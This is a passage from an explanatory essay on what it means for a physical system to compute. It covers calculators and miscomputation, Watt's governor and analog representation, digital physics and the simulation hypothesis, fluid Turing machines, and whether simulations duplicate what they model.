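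On Shagrir's view, the calculator computes because its voltages represent numbers and the relations between the voltages mirror the relations between the numbers. A bridge that merely sways represents nothing, so it does not compute. He allows that any physical system could perform some computation under certain circumstances, so the bridge could compute if its displacements came to represent sums.

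Not every change in meaning changes the computation. Shagrir says his calculator would still perform the same computation if 0 stood for an apple and 1 for an orange. Meaning matters because it can affect which physical states are grouped together. Shagrir agrees that circuits respond to voltages and not to their meanings; his claim is about how to classify what the circuit does.

Campbell and Yang raise the main objection, that this account is circular if it is used to explain the mind. Many philosophers hope to explain how thoughts can be about things by saying that the brain computes. If computing already requires states that are about things, this explanation assumes what it was supposed to explain. Shagrir replies that there is very little evidence that computation plays this role in science. Another possible reply is to explain representation separately, for instance by causes or evolutionary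 history, and then use it to define computing. This avoids the circle, but the separate theory must then explain how thoughts can be about things, which many people wanted computation to explain.

The objection doesn't work against what Shagrir says about calculators, because people give the numerals on the keys and display their meaning. Explaining how people came to think about numbers doesn't require calculators.

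### Encoding and decoding

Horsman and colleagues focus on how people use the calculator. In their example, six friends splitting a £50 restaurant bill turn the task into an abstract problem, 50 divided by 6, and encode it in a phone by pressing keys. The circuits run, and the friends decode the display as an amount of money. Horsman and colleagues say that without encoding and decoding there is no computation, only a physical process.

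On this account, the calculator computes when someone uses it to find an answer. The bridge also computes if an engineer encodes numbers as forces and reads off their sum, but the engineer must be able to trust the result. *Abstraction/Representation Theory for Heterotic Physical Computing* (2015) includes a good theory of the device in its definition of a computer, because only someone who knows how a device behaves can rely on it for an answer they don't already have.

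This sounds like Searle's view, but Horsman and colleagues insist that the presence of a user is an objective fact. Someone watching a student with a calculator can test whether the student is putting numbers in and taking numbers out. A cat that walked across a keyboard and happened to type a program for solving a differential equation would not be solving the equation, because cats can't encode differential equations. But we can also observe whether people use a rock as a chair, and that is still not a fact about the rock alone, so Searle could accept everything they say about the student.

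The user may also be someone other than the person doing the arithmetic. When human computers worked in teams on long calculations, each doing a small repetitive task, they were part of the computer, not its users.

Requiring a user for computation has strange results. Suppose someone starts a long calculation and dies before it finishes. Horsman and colleagues accept that if nobody decodes the output, the machine is not computing, even though its circuits do exactly what they would have done otherwise. They say an Egyptian inscription was likewise only potentially a communication during the centuries when nobody could read hieroglyphs. The comparison is less convincing for calculators, because it implies that whether a machine was computing at noon can depend on whether someone reads the display at one o'clock. Piccinini can say that the machine computed the answer and nobody read it, which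 seems more natural.

The user need not be human, and according to the 2026 paper by Horsman and colleagues, even a bacterium can encode and decode. An earlier study by the group treats bacteria as the users of their own signalling. Living things could then compute without people, but the requirement for a user becomes less clear, because there has to be a good reason why a bacterium can be its own user and a planet can't.

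A calculator that someone is using satisfies all four accounts, which is why there is so little disagreement about it. The calculator under the falling book is a better test. It computes on Piccinini's account because it has the function of adding, but not on the account of Horsman and colleagues, because nobody has encoded anything.

### Getting a sum wrong

A calculator with a faulty connection might lose the carry from the units column when adding 53 and 47. It adds 3 and 7 and writes 0, then adds 5 and 4 and writes 9, so it displays 90. Piccinini calls this miscomputation, which occurs when a mechanism is computing a function f on an input i but gives an output other than f(i). Here f is addition, i is the pair 53 and 47, and f(i) is 100.

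To apply this definition, one has to know that the faulty calculator is still computing addition, and its behaviour alone doesn't show this. Of the 100 possible pairs of final digits, 45 produce a carry, so the calculator gets nearly half of all sums wrong. But its outputs always match a different function, addition without carrying from the units. If computing a function only means matching it, the calculator computes this other function perfectly. A buyer would still call it faulty, because it was sold to do ordinary addition.

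All four accounts can explain why 90 is wrong. Searle can say that the user wanted a sum. For Piccinini, the calculator's function is to add, even when it fails to. Shagrir can say that the voltages represent 53, 47 and 90, and that 90 isn't the sum of the other two. For Horsman and colleagues, addition is the fixed standard, so the device needs repair. A purely causal account has no such standard unless it takes one from the device's design or use.

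Some wrong answers are not miscomputations. If the user types 35 instead of 53, the calculator correctly shows 82. A design fault is harder to classify. The Intel Pentium processor had a well-known bug in the unit that handles numbers with decimal points. Horsman and colleagues describe the bug as a software error frozen into the hardware. The chips did what their circuits made them do, so whether they malfunctioned depends on whether their function was to follow the circuit design or to get the arithmetic right.

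The Millennium Bridge failed as a bridge on its opening day, but it didn't give a wrong answer, because no position of the deck was the correct answer to anything. If someone uses a bridge to add forces, however, it can give a wrong answer while still obeying the laws of physics. For example, a very strong pull might stretch the steel out of proportion to the force, so that the engineer gets 103 as the sum of 53 and 47.

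People use soap films, for example, to find the shortest network connecting several points, because a film tends to settle into a shape with low energy. Horsman and colleagues note that a film sometimes gets stuck in a longer network, and they blame the error on the simple theory that soap films always find the minimum. The film has made a mistake only to someone who wanted the shortest network.

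## Does a steam-engine governor compute?

In the late eighteenth century, James Watt fitted steam engines with a centrifugal governor, which keeps their speed nearly constant. An engine tends to speed up when the fire burns hotter or when someone disconnects a machine it is driving, and the governor responds by reducing the supply of steam. A small computer could do the same job. This makes the governor a harder case than a swaying bridge, because swaying isn't a job that anyone could give to a computer.

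The engine's flywheel turns an upright spindle. Two hinged arms hang from the spindle, each with a metal ball at its end, and the faster the spindle turns, the further the balls swing outward and upward. A linkage connects the arms to the throttle valve, so rising arms close the valve and falling arms open it. If the engine runs too fast, the arms rise, less steam reaches the engine, and it slows down.

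### Two ways to control an engine

In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder compares Watt's governor with an imaginary one that works by calculation. The imaginary governor follows these instructions:

1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the target speed.
3. If they are the same, go back to step 1.
4. If not, measure the steam pressure, calculate how much it should change, and calculate how far the valve must move to change it.
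5. Move the valve and go back to step 1.

Suppose the target is 60 turns a minute and the flywheel is making 66. A computing governor subtracts one number from the other, works out a correction and closes the valve a little. A person with two gauges, a pencil and paper could follow the same instructions, though probably not fast enough. Watt's governor controls the engine's speed without storing a target or doing any subtraction.

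Either device would do for most purposes, but they don't control the engine in exactly the same way. An engine with a lighter load needs less steam, so Watt's valve has to stay further closed. For that, the arms have to stay higher, which requires a slightly higher speed. Watt's governor therefore lets the engine settle a little above its old speed, whereas the imaginary one would bring it back to 60.

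### The equation for the arms

Let θ be the angle between the arms and the vertical, and let ω be the speed of the engine. Van Gelder gives this equation for how the arms move:

```
acceleration of θ = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r × velocity of θ
```

Here n is the gearing between the engine and the spindle, g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms and r measures the friction at the hinges. The first term is the outward effect of the spinning, and the second is gravity, which pulls the arms back down. The third is friction, which slows the arms whichever way they are moving. Without friction, they would keep swinging back and forth past their resting angle.

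When the arms settle, their velocity and acceleration are both zero, so the first two terms must be equal. Unless the arms are hanging straight down, this means that

cos θ = g / (l × (nω)²)

If the arms are half a metre long and the spindle turns once for every turn of the engine, the formula gives these angles:

| Engine speed (turns per minute) | Steady angle of the arms |
|---|---|
| 42 or less | 0° |
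| 48 | 39.1° |
| 54 | 52.2° |
| 60 | 60.2° |
| 66 | 65.8° |

The equation treats ω as fixed, so by itself it describes a governor disconnected from the throttle. In a working engine, the angle of the arms sets the throttle, the throttle affects the engine's speed, and the speed affects the angle. Van Gelder therefore adds a second equation, in which the change in the engine's speed depends on the throttle setting. Predicting what the engine will do requires solving the two equations together.

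A computer can simulate Watt's governor in short time steps, as it can a bridge. This simulation is a different program from the one the imaginary governor runs, and Watt's governor runs neither. The simulation calculates arm angles and has no effect on any engine, while the control program uses speeds, pressures and valve settings to move a physical valve, without ever calculating an arm angle.

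### Van Gelder's argument

Van Gelder takes computing to be manipulating representations step by step, according to rules. He argues that Watt's governor doesn't do this. It contains no symbols for speed or pressure. Its flywheel, arms and valve all move at the same time, so it doesn't measure first and adjust afterwards, and any division of their motion into separate operations would be arbitrary. The engine's speed and the angle of the arms also continuously determine each other, whereas in the imaginary governor the measured speed stays unchanged in memory while the device calculates the adjustment.

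This is a good argument that Watt's governor doesn't follow the five instructions. An engineer could change the number stored in the imaginary governor from 60 to 30, and the engine would slow to half its speed. Watt's governor has no such number. To get the same arm angle at half the speed, the engineer would have to alter its parts, for example by fitting arms four times as long or doubling the gearing.

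Like the Millennium Bridge, Watt's governor doesn't run the program that simulates it. But the governor also does a useful job that a program could do, so success at a task doesn't show that a system runs a program, even if the most obvious way to do the task is to calculate.

Van Gelder's point about smooth motion is weaker on its own. The voltages in a laptop also change continuously, and electrical engineers describe them with equations much like the one for the arms. A laptop still counts as digital because nearby voltages represent the same digit. The governor doesn't group angles this way, since even a slight rise in the arms closes the valve slightly.

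### Does the angle represent the speed?

Much of van Gelder's case depends on his claim that the angle of the arms does not represent the speed of the engine. The philosopher Bechtel argues in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* that it does. On his account, one thing represents another if it carries information about it for some user and has the function of doing so. The user can be another part of the same machine. In Watt's governor, the angle carries information about the flywheel's speed, and the valve mechanism uses that information.

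Van Gelder had observed that the usual explanations of the governor never mention representation. Bechtel replies that they don't need the word because they already describe a representation. The flywheel's speed can't open or close a valve directly, so Watt added the spindle and arms to turn speed into an angle, which can. People leave this unsaid because the machine is so simple, but it is the first thing one would point out to someone who didn't understand the governor.

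Van Gelder also argued that the angle doesn't match the speed most of the time. If the engine suddenly goes from 60 turns a minute to 66, the arms take a moment to rise from 60.2 to 65.8 degrees, and they already move the valve on the way up. Bechtel replied that a representation can be late or wrong. If rust jammed the arms at 60 degrees while the engine raced, it would be natural to say they misrepresented its speed.

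Van Gelder thought the deepest reason to deny that the arm angle represents the engine's speed was that the two determine each other, a relationship he considered too subtle for the idea of representation to capture. Bechtel sees no conflict, because one thing can stand in for another and also help to change it, as when a driver watches a speedometer while easing off the accelerator.

Bechtel's replies show that none of van Gelder's reasons rules out representation, but it is less clear that representation adds anything to the explanation. Speed raises the arms and the arms close the valve, and someone who knew only this could predict everything the governor does. They would not know why the arms are there, though. On the Millennium Bridge, the deck and the walkers also drove each other, but nobody would say that a walker's sideways push represented the deck's velocity, because nobody put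 the walkers there to provide information about it. Bechtel's argument therefore depends, much like Piccinini's account of the calculator, on the device having been designed for a purpose.

Bechtel also shows that van Gelder exaggerated the contrast between the two governors. Van Gelder said that the imaginary one divides its task among separate modules, which he associated with computing. But Watt's governor has modules too, even though it doesn't work in a sequence of steps. Steam drives the flywheel, spinning raises the arms, and a mechanical linkage moves the valve, each by a different physical principle.

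### Computing without digits

Even if the angle represents the speed, it doesn't follow that the governor computes. A mercury thermometer represents the temperature, but few people would call it a computer.

In *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, Eliasmith (1997) objects that van Gelder uses "computation" too narrowly, as if all computing involved manipulating symbols. Researchers who model the mind with neural networks generally say their networks compute. Two of them, Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski, define a computer as a physical device whose states change through causal interactions. The governor easily meets this definition, but so does a footbridge if "device" covers anything people build. Van Gelder later acknowledged that almost anything computes in a loose enough sense.

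Analog computers offer a better reason to think that the governor might compute, because engineers built them for calculation and they don't use digits. In an essay for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, Maley explains the difference between analog and digital representation with two thermometers that both show 29 degrees. One displays the digits 2 and 9. The other has a column of liquid 29 centimetres high, with each centimetre standing for one degree. The column grows by a centimetre with each degree, but both digits change when the temperature rises from 29 to 30, and only one changes when it rises from 30 to 31. In analog representation, one magnitude stands for another, so that more of the first means more (or less) of the second.

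The same difference exists inside computers. Maley notes that a digital computer can store the number 86 as the eight binary digits 01010110, with a separate voltage for each, while an analog computer can store it as a single voltage of 86 volts.

Some historical analog computers worked in discrete steps, so Maley (2020) argues in *Analog Computation and Representation* that it is a mistake to equate "analog" with "continuous", as people often do. The second hand of many clocks also moves in steps, but its angle still represents the number of seconds. So the smooth movement of the governor's arms doesn't prevent the governor from computing or make it an analog computer.

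Maley defines analog computing as computing with analog representations. Like all computing, on his account, it requires a mechanism that manipulates representations through the property that does the representing. For example, someone can add 3 and 4 by laying a three-centimetre stick end to end with a four-centimetre stick and measuring the total length. Moving the same sticks around would not be computing if their lengths didn't represent anything.

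### Does the governor pass Maley's test?

Maley doesn't discuss the governor in these works, but his test is easy to apply to it. Above about 42 turns a minute, the steady angle of the arms increases with the engine's speed, though not linearly. If Bechtel is right that the angle represents the speed, it is an analog representation. The linkage also responds to the angle itself, since raising the balls would move the valve but painting them red would not.

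One might object that the governor doesn't manipulate the representation, since it only measures a speed and acts on it. When someone adds with sticks, the resulting length stands for a number, whereas the governor's valve opening just lets steam through and doesn't seem to stand for anything.

However, one of Maley's own examples of computing is very similar to the governor. Some moths have ears that respond to the calls of hunting bats, and certain nerve cells fire more often when the call is louder. The moth steers away from the sound when the firing rate is low, and makes sudden, erratic movements, such as closing its wings, when the rate is high. Maley says that the firing rate represents how close the bat is, and that the moth's nervous system computes with it. The result here is also an action, not another number. The nerve cells do switch the moth between two kinds of behaviour, which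 the governor's linkage doesn't do, but Maley's definition doesn't require this.

Whether the governor passes depends mainly on what counts as representation, and this is a difficulty for Maley. In *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, Maley (2023) criticizes Piccinini's account for counting too many things as computers. His example is an ordinary door lock, in which a key lifts a row of pins and the lock opens only if every pin is at the right height. The lock has a function, and it follows a rule that depends on the heights and not on the key's colour or material. Maley concludes that the lock computes on Piccinini's account, as do lawn sprinklers, lifts and bicycle gears, which he thinks is plainly wrong. By the same reasoning, Watt's governor would compute too. A defender of Piccinini could reply that a lock has to hold a real door shut and a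 governor has to control real steam, so what they do isn't independent of the physical medium in the way that adding is.

Maley wants to exclude locks from computation by requiring representation. But on Bechtel's generous account, the pins in a lock seem to represent the shape of the key. Their heights carry information about it, the locking mechanism uses that information, and the locksmith put the pins there for this purpose. If this is enough for representation, locks pass Maley's test too. If Maley adopts a stricter account to keep locks out, the governor may also fail. He acknowledges that nobody has a complete theory of representation, so his test can't yet settle either case.

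### What depends on the word "compute"

Whether the governor is an analog computer depends on how one defines computing and representation. On any definition, it does not follow van Gelder's five instructions, as anyone can see by taking it apart. People who disagree about whether to call it a computer can still agree on this, and on how fast the engine will run with a given load.

Van Gelder was interested in the governor because he thought minds might resemble it more than they resemble Turing machines. Eliasmith accepts that the governor has no representations but doubts that we can learn much about minds from it. The definition of a Turing machine specifies a precise class of systems, but the governor is a single example, and van Gelder doesn't say exactly how a brain would have to resemble it.

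If analog devices can compute, the governor is not the example of an alternative to computation that van Gelder wanted, but it is still an example of an alternative to following a program. Suppose one psychologist thinks people make decisions by working through a list of options in order, and another thinks several quantities in the brain suppress one another until one dominates. Even if both call the process computation, they disagree about what happens in the brain, and experiments on the timing of decisions could favour one theory.

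## Is the universe a computation?

Some physicists and computer pioneers have proposed digital physics, the view that everything physical consists of computation, including a laptop's weight and heat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two claims that supporters of digital physics tend to make together. One is that some computational rule describes the physical world exactly. The other is that the world consists of computation and needs no physical material to carry it out.

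### Worlds made of cells

Konrad Zuse, a German engineer who built some of the earliest computers, and the American computer scientist Edward Fredkin proposed that the universe is a giant cellular automaton. The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a well-known cellular automaton, gives an idea of how this might work. Its cells form a flat grid, and each is on or off. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off comes on if exactly three are. Here is one pattern over four steps, with # for a cell that is on:

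```
start      step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

After four steps, the original shape reappears one cell lower and one cell further right. On an otherwise empty grid, it will keep travelling for ever, although no cell moves. If Zuse and Fredkin are right, a moving particle could be a pattern like this in cells far too small for present experiments to detect.

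For this to be literally true, every basic physical quantity would have to be limited to finitely many values. Space and time would have to come in steps, or emerge from something that does, whereas most physics assumes that they are continuous. Fredkin's hypothesis is testable in principle, but there is no direct evidence for it. It appeals mainly because it would make exact calculation possible. *A Dialogue Concerning Two World Systems* (Dodig-Crnkovic and Müller, 2009) quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who was bothered that under the known laws a computer needs infinitely many operations to work out what happens in even a tiny region of space. A finite number of cells would need only finitely many operations. But as the encyclopedia entry notes, wanting exact models is no reason to expect that they are possible.

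The physicist Stephen Wolfram studied simple automata such as rule 110 and found that short rules can produce very complicated patterns. This makes it easier to believe that a short rule could underlie physics, but it isn't evidence that one does.

Quantum mechanics is a problem for all these proposals. A qubit, the quantum version of a binary digit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and the joint state of several qubits can't always be broken down into a separate state for each. In general, describing 300 qubits takes 2^300 numbers, about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The physicist Seth Lloyd therefore proposes that the universe is a quantum computer. His proposal fits the experiments, but one can read it as ordinary quantum mechanics described in computing terms, in which case the experiments are no reason to prefer it to the usual theory.

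### Can a Turing machine simulate every physical process?

In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a physical version of the Church-Turing thesis, quoted in *Simulation Quantization* (Wolman, 2015). According to this thesis, a universal computing machine "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every "finitely realizable" physical system. Deutsch had a quantum computer in mind, but a Turing machine can calculate whatever a quantum computer can, though possibly far more slowly. By "perfectly" Deutsch meant that the simulator gives the same outputs as the system for the same inputs. The simulator may work quite differently inside, so even a perfect simulation doesn't reveal how the system produces its behaviour.

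Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, uses a more cautious version, in which a Turing machine given enough information about the present can predict anything that an experiment could measure. He points out that nobody has proposed an experiment that would fully specify a closed system's starting condition and then measure something that no computer could have predicted, even in theory. This version needs a small change to cover random events such as radioactive decay. One can give the machine an extra tape of random digits, so that it reproduces the probabilities but not the particular outcomes.

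Some mathematical results appear to contradict these claims. They depend on Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will halt or run for ever. If such a program existed, someone could write another that used it to predict its own behaviour and then did the opposite.

In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards used a related fact to describe a wave with a computable starting shape and a later value that no Turing machine can compute. A number is computable if one program can work out as many of its digits as anyone asks for. A simplified example shows how the wave can fail this test. Number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, run them all a little at a time, and list the ones that halt in the order in which they do so. Let a(n) be the number of the nth program on the list. Now take a pressure wave in three-dimensional space that is the same in every direction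 from a centre and momentarily still. At distances r close to 1, let its pressure be the sum, over every n, of

```
2^(−a(n)) × sin(2^n × (r − 1)) / 2^n
```

The nth ripple has a strength of at most 1/2^n, so adding up the first 20 gives the pressure to within a millionth. But later ripples are finer as well as weaker, so they can still be steep. At r = 1, the nth ripple has a slope of 2^(−a(n)). No Turing machine can compute the sum of these slopes, because its kth binary digit is 1 if program k halts and 0 if it doesn't.

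The wave then travels inward and focuses at the centre. If it moves at speed 1, then by the wave equation the pressure at the centre at time 1 is f(1) + f′(1), where f is the starting pressure and f′ is its slope. Every ripple is zero at r = 1, so f(1) is zero and the pressure at the centre equals the uncomputable slope f′(1).

No real wave could do this. If r = 1 is a metre, the 36th ripple is already about as narrow as an atom, and the construction needs infinitely many ripples. The starting wave is also rougher than physicists usually assume, because its slope has no continuous rate of change. Pour-El and Richards showed that the difficulty disappears if one measures the difference between two waves by its energy, both at the start and later. An experiment also yields only a finite number of digits, and some program can always print them, since it can simply contain them. But no single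 program can give this wave's pressure at the centre to whatever accuracy one requests.

A material's spectral gap is the energy needed to raise it from its lowest energy state to the next. In 2015, Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf described a family of materials, modelled as grids of quantum particles, in which the forces between neighbouring particles encode a Turing machine. They proved that whether a material in this family has a gap depends on whether its machine halts, so no program can decide the question for all of them.

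This result holds only for an infinitely large grid. A computer could in principle calculate the energy levels of any finite piece, but there is no general method for working out how large a piece one would have to examine to learn about the infinite grid. The materials are also highly contrived, and their particles have an enormous number of possible states. Wolpert argues that such properties can't be measured experimentally and so don't contradict his version of the thesis.

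### Fluids that run Turing machines

Cardona, Miranda and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3*, designed a fluid flow that carries out the steps of a Turing machine. A particle that starts at a suitable point will eventually enter a certain region if and only if the machine halts.

Their method, which builds on earlier work by Cristopher Moore, stores the whole tape in the particle's position. In a slightly simplified version, the particle starts in a square with sides of length 1. The symbols to the left of the machine's head, beginning with the nearest, give its x coordinate. The scanned symbol and those to the right give y. Both coordinates are in base 3, with the digit 2 standing for the symbol 1. Suppose the two nearest symbols on the left are 1s, the head is on a 0, the next symbol on the right is a 1, and the rest of the tape is blank (all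 0s). If the head moves one square to the right, the 0 it was on joins the left-hand side:

```
                x                  y
before    0.22  = 8/9        0.02 = 2/9
after     0.022 = 8/27       0.2  = 2/3
```

Now x is a third of what it was and y is three times as large. The flow can therefore move the head by squeezing part of the square in one direction and stretching it by the same factor in the other, which keeps the area the same, as an incompressible fluid requires. The flow changes the machine's symbols and states by moving blocks of the square. Because two particles of fluid can't merge, the machine must never reach the same configuration from two different ones. Some universal Turing machines meet this condition. The flow carries the particle round a loop, and each time the particle returns to the square, its position encodes the machine's next configuration.

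Cardona and colleagues warn against a simpler scheme in which the particle's starting position encodes the machine's entire future. Like Putnam's labels for the rock, that scheme would supply the answer at the start. In their own flow, one can compute the starting point from the machine's input without knowing whether the machine will halt. Wolpert distinguishes flows that merely reach the right region from systems that emulate a universal machine. This flow also matches the machine's intermediate steps, so it computes by any causal account of implementation.

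The fluid is still a mathematical one, with no viscosity, and it fills a curved three-dimensional space whose distances Cardona and his co-authors chose to suit the flow. It must also be perfectly continuous. In a square a metre wide, changing the 21st symbol on one side of the tape moves the particle by about 2 × 10^-10 metres, roughly the width of an atom.

Later work removed some of these idealizations, though not all at once. *Towards a Fluid computer* (2024) describes a flow without viscosity in ordinary space, and its construction tolerates disturbances that fade quickly enough with distance. In *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry* (2025), Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues constructed steady flows that work with any viscosity, but again in specially shaped spaces. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof for a viscous fluid in a box where fluid leaving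 through one face re-enters through the opposite face.

*What the Machine Invented* (2026), which catalogues the methods in that release, shows how much an outside force can do. One chooses a smooth flow that starts from rest and doesn't compress the fluid, then uses the equations to calculate the force that would drive the fluid along it. This differs from moving the particle by hand because the force stops changing after time 1, so nobody has to supply the machine's later steps, and because designing the force doesn't require knowing whether the machine will halt.

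The mathematician Terence Tao suggested that fluid computers might help show whether the equations for viscous fluids can break down, with part of the fluid reaching infinite speed. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had found such a breakdown in a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, and that it had checked their work with the programming language Lean (Smithsonian Magazine, *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, 2026). Real water is made of molecules and can't reach infinite speed, so it could not follow such a solution to the point of breakdown.

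A modelled fluid can carry out a computation, but only because someone designed its motion to match a machine's steps. Even then, the fluid has pressures and velocities that do not appear in the machine's table of rules.

### From being simulable to being a computation

Suppose a Turing machine can predict everything measurable. A universe made of ordinary matter with computable laws would then give the same measurements as a universe that was a program, so successful predictions are no evidence that our universe is a program. For the same reason, as Wolpert notes, no experiment could rule out that a program produces everything we measure.

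Müller's hurricane argument is meant to show that the identity claim is false, and not merely unsupported. He states the claim in terms of supervenience: A supervenes on B if things can't differ in A without differing in B. The look of a Rembrandt supervenes on its physical properties, since an exact physical copy would look the same. Its price doesn't, since the copy would sell for much less. If physical processes supervene on computation, the argument runs as follows:

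1. Any two processes that carry out the same computation are physically the same.
2. A perfect hurricane program carries out the same computation as a hurricane.
3. So running the program produces a hurricane.

Müller rejects line 1 and cites Deutsch in support, although Deutsch has used the slogan that the world is made of qubits. Deutsch argues that computation is universal, meaning that its laws are the same whatever the hardware, so they can't explain the hardware. For example, they don't explain why some technologies are possible and others aren't.

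A digital physicist can instead reject line 2 by arguing that the identity claim is about the lowest level of the world. Someone could build a computer out of patterns in the Game of Life and use it to run a second Game of Life. The travelling shape would have five "on" cells in the inner game, but in the outer game it would be a vast arrangement of cells that looked nothing like that shape. Similarly, a computer running a hurricane program consists of electrons and silicon atoms, so its lowest-level cells would go through quite different steps from those of moving air and water. On this view, only something that matched the hurricane cell by cell would have to be a hurricane.

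This is a good answer to the hurricane argument, but the digital physicist can no longer cite weather programs as evidence, because the computation in a weather program is not the one that the hurricane supposedly consists of. Universality also makes the lowest level hard to identify. Rule 110 can run the Game of Life, so observers inside a Life world could not tell whether their cells were the bottom level or patterns in some other automaton. Deutsch's question about hardware therefore arises again at the level that the digital physicist hoped was the lowest.

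Another question is what the cells are. If they are physical, the world contains something besides computation. Fredkin suggested that the computer may be in another universe, but this leaves open what that universe is made of. Others hold that the computations are abstract, like numbers, or that reality is pure structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics object that nobody has plausibly explained how purely computational entities could produce physical qualities and causes.

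*Universe creation on a computer* argues that a digital simulation is only a physical process in the computer's components, so nobody could live inside one. Wolpert proves that if a universe's behaviour is computable and the universe can contain a universal computer, it could in theory contain a computer that simulates the whole universe, including the computer itself. By contrast with the first paper, he says that the copies of a person in such a simulation would all equally be that person. His theorem shows only that their behaviour would match, so concluding that they are the same person also requires something like Müller's line 1.

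In her dialogue with Müller, the computer scientist Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic argues that the universe is an unconventional computer in which each process calculates its own governing function. Müller objects that a theory can be elegant and cover everything without being true. In *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*, Aaronson asks how the universe could avoid being computational in the broad sense of the term. If it couldn't, calling it computational is uninformative. By contrast, Zuse and Fredkin's proposal would be false if any basic physical quantity were truly continuous.

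### Does undecidability rule out a simulated universe?

*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (Faizal, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) argues that the universe cannot be a simulation. It treats a complete theory of physics as a finite list of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving consequences. If the theory is consistent and includes arithmetic, Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements in its language cannot be proved from the axioms. The paper takes these statements to include physical facts, such as the detailed state of a black hole. A simulation follows an algorithm, so the paper concludes that a simulation would leave such facts out.

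They also appeal to a theorem by Gregory Chaitin about the complexity of a string of symbols, meaning the length of the shortest program that prints it. They take the theorem to mean that a theory can't prove or disprove any sentence whose complexity is above a certain limit. Chaitin proved something narrower, that a theory can't prove that any particular string's complexity is above a certain limit. A sentence can be extremely complex and still easy to prove, for example if it has the form "P or not P" and P is a long, patternless statement.

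Redden (2025) replies in *Provability vs. Execution* that a program can follow rules without proving every truth about where they lead. No general method can tell whether a pattern in the Game of Life will ever settle down, but to find the next state of a cell, a computer only has to count its neighbours. Similarly, one can calculate where the particle in the fluid computers will be after any given time, even though no program can determine in every case whether it will ever reach the region. A commenter in *Universe can't be a simulation?* (2025), a forum discussion of the argument, points out that the argument would apply equally to the Game of Life, which any laptop can run.

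This objection is decisive unless the missing truths affect what happens next. Faizal and his co-authors cite undecidable problems in physics, including the spectral gap, as support. But a simulation of a material doesn't have to decide whether an infinite version of that material would have a spectral gap. They also rely on a widely disputed argument by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose that human mathematicians can grasp truths no algorithm can reach.

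Redden says that showing no algorithm could reproduce the universe would require evidence of hypercomputation, a physical process that computes something no Turing machine can. A hypothetical example is a machine that takes one second for its first step, half a second for its second, a quarter of a second for its third, and so on. It would complete infinitely many steps in two seconds, so it could determine whether any given program halts. Nobody has shown that such a machine could exist.

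*Computation Without a Simulator*, a LessWrong post its author wrote with an AI agent, accepts the formal results but argues that computation doesn't need anyone to run it. The distinction is useful because the universe could be a cellular automaton without being a simulation on someone's computer. But the distinction alone doesn't answer Faizal and his co-authors. Their argument concerns what any algorithm can produce, so if it worked, it would count against the cellular automaton too.

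In 2025 the astrophysicist Franco Vazza argued that a universe like ours could not simulate another like it, because of physical limits such as the energy needed to store and process information. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, a response to Vazza, objects that this misses the basic premise of the simulation hypothesis as the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated it. A computer outside our universe might have far more energy and obey different laws. Wolpert's proof that a universe could simulate itself doesn't conflict with Vazza's conclusion, because Wolpert leaves open whether our laws of physics would allow anyone to build the computer.

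## What does a simulated hurricane or stomach reproduce?

A computer running a weather program is a physical system, just as a storm is, so we can ask which of a storm's properties the running program has, whether or not storms compute. It obviously lacks some of them. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, pointed out that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched or a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood. He thought that people who expect a simulated mind to be a mind confuse simulation with duplication.

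Searle's explanation is that the same program can run on very different materials. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum showed how to build a computer from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. That computer could run the rainstorm program too, so the program alone can't produce any property that the stones and paper lack while running it. According to Searle, a program's only causal power is to produce its own next stage when a machine runs it. Anything else the machine does, such as getting warm, is due to that particular machine.

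In *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, Harnad (2012) argues that a program can describe a furnace's causes and effects well enough to explain how it works, but that running the program won't heat a house. Similarly, the equation x² + y² = r² describes a circle but isn't round. Harnad accepts that the computer has its own causal structure, but says it is the wrong one because it consists of circuits executing an algorithm. The program mirrors the furnace only in that people can interpret its symbols as fuel, flames and air.

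A computer simulating a furnace gives off a little heat, but it would also do so while simulating a refrigerator. An engineer could warm a house by connecting the simulation's output to an electric heater, but the heat would come from the heater.

Harnad accepts that a working heart can be made of something other than muscle. A synthetic heart can pump blood because it has the physical properties that pumping requires. A simulated heart lacks those properties, so it can't pump anything, however accurate the simulation is.

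### Causal topology

Chalmers agrees that a simulated hurricane is not a hurricane, but he argues that a running simulation is more than a description. While a program is abstract, in a machine running it, voltages in one circuit physically cause changes in the voltages of another. If the machine is suitably designed, its parts affect one another in the same pattern as the parts of the system it simulates. Chalmers calls this pattern the system's causal topology. It includes what parts the system has and how each part's state depends on the others, but not what the parts are made of or what kind of connection links them.

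A heated room makes a small example. Suppose the room is either cold (0) or warm (1), and its furnace is either off (0) or on (1). A thermostat turns the furnace on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. The room becomes warm if the furnace is on and cold if it is off. Starting with a cold room and the furnace off, this gives a cycle of four stages:

```
next room    = present furnace
next furnace = opposite of present room

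room       0   0   1   1   0
furnace    0   1   1   0   0
```

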